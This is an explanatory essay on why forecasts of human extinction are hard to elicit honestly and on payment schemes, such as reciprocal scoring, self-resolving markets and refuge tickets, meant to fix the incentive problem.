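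Answers can vary widely even when the wording stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys in which Greenberg asked the same question, each with more than 200 participants. The median answer was 1 per cent in one and 0.00001 per cent in the other. In another study, by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest answer participants could choose was 1 per cent, which was labelled "No chance, almost no chance".

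An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less sensitive to format, because the specialists had already formed their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller for them and still matter a lot. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group. Until someone does, we can learn little about the effect of payment by comparing a betting price with a survey answer, because the two also differ in format.

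### Extinction questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting sites seem to offer a better test, because they reward people according to what happens. Metaculus awards points, Manifold uses play money, and Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. However, American regulators can stop regulated exchanges from offering contracts on events such as war and terrorism.

None of these sites can reward anyone for correctly forecasting extinction. Play money cannot do so either, because it is valuable mainly for the status it brings among other users.

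Metaculus forecasters can answer an extinction question without tying up any money, so locked-up capital distorts prices only on the trading sites.

A market price is therefore weak evidence of what traders believe. If a ten-year extinction contract trades at 4 per cent, its buyers could believe extinction is 29 per cent likely, provided they value money after extinction at a tenth of its normal worth and would otherwise have saved their stake. But if savings earn 2 per cent a year, a seller who thinks extinction impossible would refuse to sell for less than 18 per cent. The 4 per cent price could also come from a few enthusiasts buying from each other while everyone else stays away.

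Traders who hope to resell at a profit are betting on other traders' opinions, so an alarming news story could move the price a lot without changing how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

The Metaculus forecasts of September 2023 can at least be compared with the tournament's. Metaculus rewards depend on survival, while the tournament's published forecasts were unpaid, so if the argument is right, the Metaculus forecasts should be lower, especially for the deadliest outcomes. The figures show the opposite. Metaculus gave 3.39 per cent for near extinction caused by AI, about nine times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Near extinction made up 55 per cent of the Metaculus figure for an AI catastrophe, whereas extinction made up 18 per cent of the superforecasters' figure and 25 per cent of the AI experts'.

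This comparison is too loose to refute the argument. Near extinction, as Metaculus defined it, could leave hundreds of millions of people alive, far more than the tournament's definition of extinction allowed. The Metaculus forecasts also came from different people, almost a year later, after the release of ChatGPT had changed many people's views of AI. But if outcome-dependent rewards lowered extinction forecasts as drastically as a k near zero implies, it would be surprising for Metaculus, which uses such rewards, to have the higher forecasts. The rewards may have a weaker effect than that, probably because points due in 2100 are too remote to tempt many people.

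### Gambling with extinction in the laboratory

Psychologists have started to study how people gamble when one outcome rules out any future gains. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, gave participants 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe one paid a penny half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one had a 47.5 per cent chance of paying 10 pence, a 47.5 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 5 per cent chance of "extinction". After extinction, a piggy bank on the screen turned into a mushroom cloud, and the player had to click through the remaining rounds without earning anything more.

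Players who went extinct kept what they had already won in the Keep version and lost it all in the Lose version. Of the 196 people who signed up, 157 passed the attention checks, 90 of them in the Keep version and 67 in the Lose version. They received $1.50 for taking part, plus their winnings.

In the Keep version, a risky choice pays 4.25 pence more on average than a safe one, but carries a 5 per cent chance of losing all future earnings. It is worth making only if expected future earnings are below 85 pence, because 5 per cent of 85 pence is 4.25 pence. Someone who gambles in every remaining round can expect to earn less than 85 pence once 43 or fewer rounds follow the current one. The best strategy is therefore to play safe for the first 56 rounds and gamble in the last 44.

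In the Lose version, past winnings are also at stake, so the best strategy is to gamble early, when there is little to lose, and become more cautious as winnings grow.

Participants followed both patterns to some extent. They took more risks towards the end of the Keep version and fewer towards the end of the Lose version. At round 50, the estimated share of risky choices was 47 per cent in Keep and 10 per cent in Lose. Players in the Keep version were still more cautious than the best strategy requires, and 23 per cent survived to the end instead of the expected 10 per cent. In the Lose version, 57 per cent survived instead of the expected 67 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance.

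These results lend some support to the premise that people respond sensibly when an event would cut off their future rewards. They don't show that people misreport probabilities, because Maier and colleagues told everyone the risk was 5 per cent and never asked them to estimate it. The players also didn't face death, so they could later spend whatever they had kept.

Maier and colleagues point to another reason why people might underrate the risk of extinction. When people learn about rare events from experience, they tend to choose as if those events were less likely than they are, and nobody has experienced human extinction. This would lower their actual credence in extinction, as well as the probability they report and the betting price.

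### Dividing a budget among risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked people to imagine running an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction, with $100 million to divide among projects against three independent dangers. Participants saw the current probability of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would occur.

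Humanity has to survive every danger, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose there are two dangers, with survival chances of 30 and 60 per cent, and the whole budget would add 10 percentage points to either. Spending everything on the graver danger gives an overall chance of 40% × 60%, or 24 per cent. An even split gives 35% × 65%, or 22.75 per cent, and spending everything on the milder danger gives 30% × 70%, or 21 per cent. In general, the money should go first to the danger where it would raise the survival chance by the largest proportion.

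Elga and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific and analysed the answers of 2,072 who passed a comprehension check. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120. For 783 people, the problems were described as reducing the chance of each disaster. For another 797, they were described as increasing the chance of avoiding each disaster. The remaining 492 saw the second description and the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster.

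In all three versions, participants spread the money too evenly and spent too little on the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. They responded better to differences in what money could achieve. Elga and colleagues fitted a rule to the choices in the original version, with one weight for the chance of survival and another for what money could achieve. The best allocations implied weights of 3.63 and 2.98, but participants' choices implied only 0.97 and 2.39. Changing the presentation made little difference. Of those who saw the multiplying factors, 59 per cent failed the check.

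Elga and colleagues found that people undervalued a precaution when the danger was already grave, as in the Russian roulette puzzle. But they told participants all the probabilities, as in the gambling task. Participants received a flat $3 whatever they chose, and the disasters were imaginary, so they had no incentive to be optimistic. The study shows that people can make poor decisions about extinction without such an incentive, but it did not test how they decide when they have one.

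### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A test needs people who form their own estimate of a risk, and it must randomly vary whether money keeps its value if the event happens. Researchers could start in the laboratory, where they can set k. Participants would estimate the chance that a hidden draw ends a game, and earn tokens for accuracy under the quadratic scoring rule. Half of them would receive one cent per token whatever happened. The others would receive one cent per token if the game went on and a tenth of a cent if it ended. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 per cent should report 20 per cent in the first group and 2.4 per cent in the second.

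This would improve on the Burkina Faso experiment, where the bonuses changed the value of further money only through risk aversion. If participants ignored the exchange rate, forecasters probably wouldn't respond to a low k outside the laboratory either. If participants did respond to it, the next step would be to ask about real extinction.

Karger describes an experiment that would be a suitable template. His team divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them questions whose answers would soon be known. One group received no reward for accuracy, another was paid under a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The unpaid group was the least accurate, and the two paid groups did about equally well. None of the questions involved a threat to anyone's life, so the similar results of the paid groups fit the argument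 about death.

Researchers could repeat this design with two more questions, one about extinction and one about a catastrophe with many survivors. All three groups would see the same wording and response format, and both paid groups would receive their money on the same date. The results should differ depending on which explanation for low extinction forecasts is correct.

| Cause of low extinction forecasts | Effect of making pay depend on the outcome | Effect on the survivable catastrophe |
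|---|---|---|
| Money is worth little after extinction | Lowers extinction forecasts | Small or none |
| People believe what comforts them | Little, unless pay encourages more careful thought | Forecasts may be low in every group |
| People misjudge small probabilities | Little, though a new format could change the answers greatly | Similar |
| People protect their reputation | Little, though signing forecasts could lower them | Weaker effect of signing |

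Small payments could make a real effect hard to detect. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum payment of $10, someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent gains less than one cent by reporting zero, and only if humanity survives. The maximum would have to be about $1,100 for that gain to reach a dollar. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent would gain $2.50 by reporting zero with the $10 maximum, so researchers should recruit people who are seriously worried.

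Extinction contracts would give clearer evidence, because a low k reduces the price people will pay for them however small the stakes. The researchers would also have to ask participants for an unpaid estimate and compensate them for tying up their money. Otherwise, a low price could have several explanations.

The experiment would need many participants because extinction forecasts vary widely. Suppose that forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 30, and that outcome-dependent pay halves the typical forecast. Researchers would then need about 390 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need more to show that the effect is stronger for extinction than for a survivable catastrophe, although asking every participant both questions would reduce the number.

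## Ways to pay forecasters that do not depend on survival

Organisers who want honest forecasts of a lethal event can try to change how they pay for them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying people for information that nobody can check, and gives the example of a firm that may go bankrupt. If an employee will be paid for an accurate forecast only after the quarter ends, their best report is that the firm will certainly survive, because they won't be paid if it goes bankrupt.

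A proper scoring rule works even when organisers can check only a few forecasts, as long as a forecast's chance of being checked doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose researchers forecast whether ten published findings will hold up, and the organiser repeats one of the studies, chosen at random. Each forecast has a one in ten chance of counting, whether or not the finding holds up. An extinction forecast doesn't meet this condition, because it counts only if humanity survives.

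### Paying more if the event happens

If money is worth k times as much to a forecaster after the event, the organiser can multiply the payment due in that case by 1/k. Let S₁(r) and S₀(r) be the payments that a proper scoring rule gives for a report of r when the event happens and when it does not. The forecaster then maximises

p · k · S₁(r) / k + (1 − p) · S₀(r)

If money is worth k times as much to a forecaster when the event happens, dividing the payment for that outcome by k cancels the difference, so the forecaster does best by reporting their credence. With a k of 0.1, a quadratic rule that pays up to $10 if the event does not happen must pay up to $100 if it does. A forecaster who honestly reports 20 per cent receives $36 if the event happens and $9.60 if it does not.

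If k is 0.001, the maximum payment rises to $10,000, and if k is zero, no payment is large enough. The organiser could save money by instead multiplying the payment made if humanity survives by k, which has the same effect on the best report. But the forecaster would then earn at most one cent if humanity survived, which is too little to make most people think hard about the question.

The organiser also has to know k. If they use the wrong value, k′, the forecaster will report their true odds multiplied by k / k′. A forecaster with a credence of 20 per cent and a k of 0.1 will report 33 per cent if the organiser assumes 0.05, and 11 per cent if the organiser assumes 0.2. Asking forecasters for their k gives them a reason to understate it, since a lower reported k brings a larger payment. Very large payments can also change k, because someone who leaves $10,000 to an heir may care less about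 the next dollar. If there is a one in four chance that anybody will survive to make the payment, the organiser must promise four times as much.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* proposes a similar solution for experts who care about the decision that follows their forecast. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Boutilier chooses a payment that, added to the expert's own benefit, makes a proper score.

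Suppose the mayor switches to the hall at a 40 per cent chance of rain, the forecaster's kickback from the hall is $4, and the mayor pays by a quadratic rule with a maximum of $100. Under this rule, a report that differs from the forecaster's credence by d lowers their expected pay by 100 × d² dollars. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 per cent therefore loses $1 on average by reporting 40 and gains $4 from the hall. The mayor can remove this incentive by deducting $4 from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall. If the kickback was really $5, the forecaster still gains $1 when she rents it, and so has reason to move the report by at most ten percentage points. Boutilier shows that the mayor can tighten this limit by making the score fall more steeply near 40 per cent, where a false report would change her decision.

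The mayor subtracts a sum because the kickback is a separate benefit, but death changes the value of every dollar, so the organiser has to multiply the payment instead. Some experts would need both corrections. For example, if an alarming forecast would bring an expert's institute more funding, the organiser should deduct the value of that funding from the score, then multiply any payment due if the event happens by 1/k.

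### Paying before the event

Paying forecasters early avoids the need to know k. Money that arrives next month buys the same things whether or not humanity dies out in 2080, so its k is 1. But nobody will know by then whether the forecast was right. The organiser can either pay a flat fee, which gives forecasters no reason to lie but also no reason to make an effort, or base each person's pay on how their forecast compares with other people's.

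The simplest way to pay people by comparing their answers is to reward them for giving the same one. Lehmann describes a computer game in which two players see the same picture and earn points if they label it identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does best to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Players do best by typing what they expect others to type, so the game discourages them from sharing rare knowledge.

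### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, try to reduce this problem by using forecasters with good track records. The organiser divides them at random into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person forecasts the event, and the organiser pays them according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose two teams of five forecast the chance of extinction by 2100, and the organiser pays $100 minus $1 for each squared percentage point of error.

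| | Forecasts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 12% | 3% |
| Team B | 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% | 4% |

The member of Team A who said 3 per cent is one percentage point from Team B's median and receives $99. The member who said 12 per cent is eight points away and receives $36. Both can be paid within days.

The member who said 12 per cent would have earned more by guessing Team B's median and reporting 4 per cent. The scheme therefore produces honest forecasts only if people's own beliefs are also their best guesses about the other team. In Karger and colleagues' model, this condition holds because everyone starts with no opinion and receives one unbiased piece of evidence. This makes a forecaster's best estimate of the truth also their best estimate of what other people's evidence will suggest.

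The two estimates differ when everyone starts from a shared opinion. Suppose everyone first puts the risk at 10 per cent, and each forecaster then sees a private clue. The clue has a 60 per cent chance of being alarming if the event is coming and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. An alarming clue should raise a forecaster's credence to 25 per cent, and a reassuring one should lower it to 5.3 per cent. But a forecaster with an alarming clue thinks each other person has only a 30 per cent chance of having one too, so they expect honest forecasts on the other team to average 11 per cent. If the organiser scores them against that average, they do best to report 11 per cent instead of 25.

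Large teams that share their evidence weaken this pull. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in an uncommon language that each person has a 10 per cent chance of finding. In a team of 50, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5 per cent, so someone who has read it should assume the other team knows about it.

Forecasters could also be lazy or collude. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if they all agree. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling, and once they agree, nobody gains by changing their answer. If everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, only the careful answer can win the prize. The astralcodexten.com post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a similar hope that teams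 who expect each other to aim for accuracy will naturally converge on the most accurate answer. Friends on opposite teams could still agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team members anonymous.

### The experimental test

The main test of reciprocal scoring is the experiment Karger described in the interview. In June 2021, members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. Karger and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,284 people. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people closest to the true outcomes, and in another to the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group could win the same prizes by lottery, regardless of accuracy.

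Karger and colleagues measured each person's error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower scores are better.

| Reward | Median error of main forecast | Median error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery (control) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the true outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

On the main measure, the small gap between the two groups offered prizes for accuracy could be due to chance. On the other measure, which also covered people's estimates of unusually low and high values, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring against the truth.

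Lehmann points out that the experiment differed from the method it was meant to test. Participants predicted the answers of an expert panel rather than each other's. The organisers scored that panel against the true outcomes, which they could not do for extinction, so the truth still influenced the answers participants were trying to predict.

Lehmann also reports that Atanasov and colleagues tested a closely related method on unlikely events, which are more like extinction. People scored against other people's combined forecasts were more accurate than those with no such incentive, and about as accurate as those scored against the outcome.

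### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score forecasters against the market's last forecast instead of the event's outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with their own knowledge, and states a new probability. After every forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and pays each of the others for moving the forecast closer to the final one.

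If the previous forecast was q₀, the forecaster reports q and the final forecast is f, the payment is

f · ln(q / q₀) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

This payment is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged as if the event's probability were f, the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues call it a cross-entropy payment, after a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. At $100 per unit of score, a forecaster who raises the forecast from 10 to 25 per cent gains about $26 if the final forecast is 40 per cent and loses about $13 if it is 5 per cent. The organiser can also run the scheme as an ordinary market, in which an extinction contract pays 40 cents if the final forecast is 40 per cent.

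Reporting one after another removes the pull towards the shared opinion. The forecaster with the alarming clue has a credence of 25 per cent. A later forecaster who sees this reported will reach 50 per cent if their own clue is alarming and 14 per cent if it is reassuring. The first forecaster thinks the later clue has a 30 per cent chance of being alarming and a 70 per cent chance of being reassuring, so they expect the later forecast to be 25 per cent on average, the same as their own.

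But this lets a forecaster mislead the person who sets the payment. Suppose the first forecaster has a reassuring clue but reports an alarming one. The next person believes this and raises their own forecast, which makes the false report look accurate. If that person is the last, lying earns $6.14 on average, while honesty earns $1.48. The lie has less effect as more people add their own clues. With four later forecasters, lying loses 12 cents on average, so honesty is the better choice.

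This is why the last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Suppose four people must forecast after each person who is scored, and the organiser wants to score about 20 people. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula then sets the chance of closing after each forecast at 1/(20 + 4), or about 4 per cent. When forecasters report, they don't know whether they will be among the last four, and each has about an 84 per cent chance of being scored.

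Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, share the same starting opinion, and know all this about each other. Different clues must lead to different forecasts, and no clue can be almost conclusive or almost worthless. The clues must also be independent of each other given the outcome, so that each later forecaster adds something new.

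Other equilibria exist. Everyone could repeat the same forecast, but they would all earn nothing because nobody would improve on the previous one. Srinivasan and colleagues also mention a less plausible equilibrium, in which everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no".

Several of these assumptions fit extinction poorly. The tournament's specialists and superforecasters evidently did not share a starting opinion, and much of their evidence came from the same reports. The evidence may also be weak. In the example with clues of 60 and 20 per cent, each extra forecaster lowers Srinivasan and colleagues' upper limit on the influence of a lie by about 9 per cent. If the clue were alarming 22 per cent of the time before an extinction and 20 per cent otherwise, each extra forecaster would lower the limit by only 0.03 per cent, and the market would need about 300 times as many forecasters for the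 same protection. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to later work.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Forecasters who are paid for agreeing with each other can all be wrong. In a second study, begun in summer 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much 13 policies would help. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

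Both were also too optimistic. The median forecasts were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020, and almost 317,000 in 2021 by the end of September. This error did not reduce the forecasters' bonuses, which depended only on the other team. The death counts eventually exposed the error, but nobody would be able to correct a shared error about extinction that way.

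Early payment also doesn't stop forecasters from understating a risk when they expect others to understate it. If everyone believes that the risk is 3 per cent but expects the others to say 0.3 per cent, they earn the most by saying 0.3 per cent too. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people who are known to be accurate, so that nobody expects a biased response. This helps less with extinction, because those people became known for forecasting events that they lived through. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15 per cent.

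In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, so they want to use reciprocal scoring alongside questions that will resolve within a few years.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. A contract could pay out in 2035 in proportion to the probability forecasters then give for extinction by 2100. The payment would arrive before most of the danger, but the forecasters of 2035 would need their own incentive to be honest. The contract would also not measure the risk of extinction before 2035.

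### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes replacing the payout with something people would want in a disaster. He imagines a refuge, perhaps in an old mine, with years of food and power. Organisers would sell tickets years in advance, each giving the holder a place in the refuge for a certain period. If a disaster struck, the experts in charge would seal the refuge with the ticket holders inside. Tickets could be traded until shortly before the disaster, and a buyer with a k of zero would still want one because it offers a chance to live.

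Ticket prices also rise and fall with incomes and interest rates. To cancel these effects, the later post *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs every refuge with an equally plain resort that offers no protection, such as a cheap hotel on top of it. The number of resort tickets that people will exchange for one refuge ticket then becomes the indicator of danger. Let v be the value of an ordinary stay, d the chance of a disaster during it, g the increase in the chance of survival that the refuge provides, and V the value of surviving. The exchange rate is

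1 + d · g · V / v

If a stay is worth $1,000, survival is worth $1 million, the chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent, and the refuge raises the chance of surviving one by 50 percentage points, then a refuge ticket is worth $1,500, or 1.5 resort tickets. A buyer who thinks a disaster is twice as likely but values life in a ruined world half as much will pay the same. The buyer's credence therefore can't be inferred from the ticket price alone, and the same is true of any payment for safety.

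Comparing two exchange rates can be more informative. Hanson suggests tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, such as a geo-engineering programme, and others valid only if it does not. If refuge tickets trade for 1.3 resort tickets with the programme and 1.6 without it, the premium for refuge tickets is half as large with the programme. If g, V and v are the same in both cases, traders must think the programme halves the chance of disaster. But they may also expect governments to adopt it only in an emergency, which would make even a helpful programme look dangerous.

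The tickets might be worthless when people need them. One reader of *Refuge Markets* expected those in power to confiscate the tickets. Hanson replies in the later post that prices remain useful as long as there is a substantial chance the refuge will honour the tickets. Confiscation would distort a comparison between policies only if it were more likely under one policy than another. In case some holders fail to arrive in time, he proposes selling lower-priority tickets to the same places.

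The cost seems manageable, though Hanson expects the whole scheme to need a subsidy. He mentions a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, which is less than $14,000 per person per year. The main limitation is that the ticket price reflects only disasters in which a refuge helps. If a danger would kill the people inside as surely as everyone else, g is zero and the danger adds nothing to the price, so the tickets measure catastrophes with some survivors but not complete extinction.

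### From near misses to extinction

Contracts on near misses pay out while forecasters are still alive to spend the money. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests contracts on a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars that involve nuclear powers, and accidents in nuclear or biological facilities.

A small distortion can remain. If a fifth of the wars in question would kill the forecaster before the contracts paid out, k would be about 0.8, and a forecaster with a credence of 5 per cent would price the contract at 4 per cent.

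The harder problem is that the market measures how often near misses happen, but the risk of extinction also depends on the ratio of catastrophes to near misses. For meteors, we can estimate this ratio mostly from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so the Earth covers about one part in 3,600 of a disc that reaches to the Moon's orbit. About one in 3,600 large meteors that cross this disc should therefore hit the Earth, or slightly more because of gravity.

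Nothing comparable exists for wars. If 20 crises have passed without a nuclear exchange, the chance of an exchange in each crisis could be zero, but it could also be 14 per cent, which would still produce 20 crises without an exchange 5 per cent of the time.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the size of past disasters. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson observes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, meaning that the chance of a disaster at least x times as large falls in proportion to x to the power −a, for some fixed a. Eight billion deaths is 8,000 times as many as one million. If a is 0.4, about one in 36 disasters that kill at least a million people would kill everyone, but if a is 1, only one in 8,000 would. The estimate also assumes that the pattern continues far beyond any disaster on record, although the last survivors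 might be much harder to kill than the first victims.

Karger and colleagues (2022) propose a way to choose short-term questions that bear on long-term risk. Forecasters estimate the risk twice, once assuming that an early event happens and once assuming that it does not. The organisers divide the difference between the two average estimates by the typical disagreement within each set. If the averages are 12 and 4 per cent and the standard deviation of each set is 4 percentage points, the ratio is 2. The ratio is close to zero for an irrelevant event, such as a baseball team winning the World Series. A high ratio shows that forecasters consider the event informative, but they could all be mistaken.

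### Letting survivors judge the risk

Under the proposal in Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to*, a panel of experts would estimate in 2100 how likely survival had been since the start of 2024. Traders bet play money in advance on the panel's estimate, so they gain nothing by betting as if the risk were zero unless they expect the panel to say it was.

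The panel states its answer as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability using two numbers, α and β. The average probability is α / (α + β). Each observed success adds one to α, so the organisers subtract one from the panel's α to remove the evidence that humanity survived. For example, if the panel chooses α = 9 and β = 1, its average chance of survival is 90 per cent. Subtracting one from α lowers that to about 89 per cent.

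This correction works if survival is the only thing the panel has learned. But by 2100 the panel will also know how dangerous the century's technology was. Suppose traders today think the risk is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 2 per cent, which gives an average of 21 per cent. Survivors are more likely to be in the safer world, so even if the panel reports the true figure exactly, its average answer among survivors will be 16.4 per cent. A panel that is nearly certain has a very large α and β, so subtracting one from α hardly changes its answer.

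The organisers could remove this remaining bias by dividing each payment by the chance of survival that the panel reports. Traders would then receive more in worlds where survival was unlikely, which makes up for the lower chance of being paid at all. The adjustment could not correct for worlds with no chance of survival.

The scheme still pays only survivors, and most of today's traders will be dead by 2100 even if humanity survives. The panel also has no more evidence than anyone else about how close humanity came to extinction when nobody noticed. Manifold's page describes the market as a proof of concept and lists only three traders.

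### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Does payment depend on survival? | What ties it to the truth | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment scaled by 1/k | Yes, and it must be larger if the event happens | The event itself, if the organiser knows k | Theory only |
| Reciprocal scoring | No, if payment is early | The knowledge and honesty of the other team | Yes, including in the extinction tournament |
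| Self-resolving market | No, if the market closes early | The evidence behind the final forecast | Its designers left experiments to later work |
| Refuge tickets | The buyer gains a chance to survive | The price of protection, if the refuge would work | Proposal only |
| Near-miss contracts | Hardly | Real near misses, plus an assumption about how they lead to extinction | Markets on lesser disasters exist |
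| Later panel | Yes, only survivors collect | The judgement of the panel | A small play-money market, due to end in 2100 |

Lehmann concludes that science, business and government should not yet rely on methods that pay people for agreeing with others, because the evidence for them is sparse and weak. Many are also so complicated that participants cannot see how what they report affects their pay, and then the payment gives them no reason to be honest. Reciprocal scoring has an advantage here because organisers can explain it in a sentence.

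An even simpler option is to pay everyone a flat fee in advance and ask them what they believe. This gives up the benefit of rewarding accuracy, which in the 2021 experiment improved the median score on the main measure by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That could be reasonable if the organiser doubts that forecasters will judge one another's views correctly.
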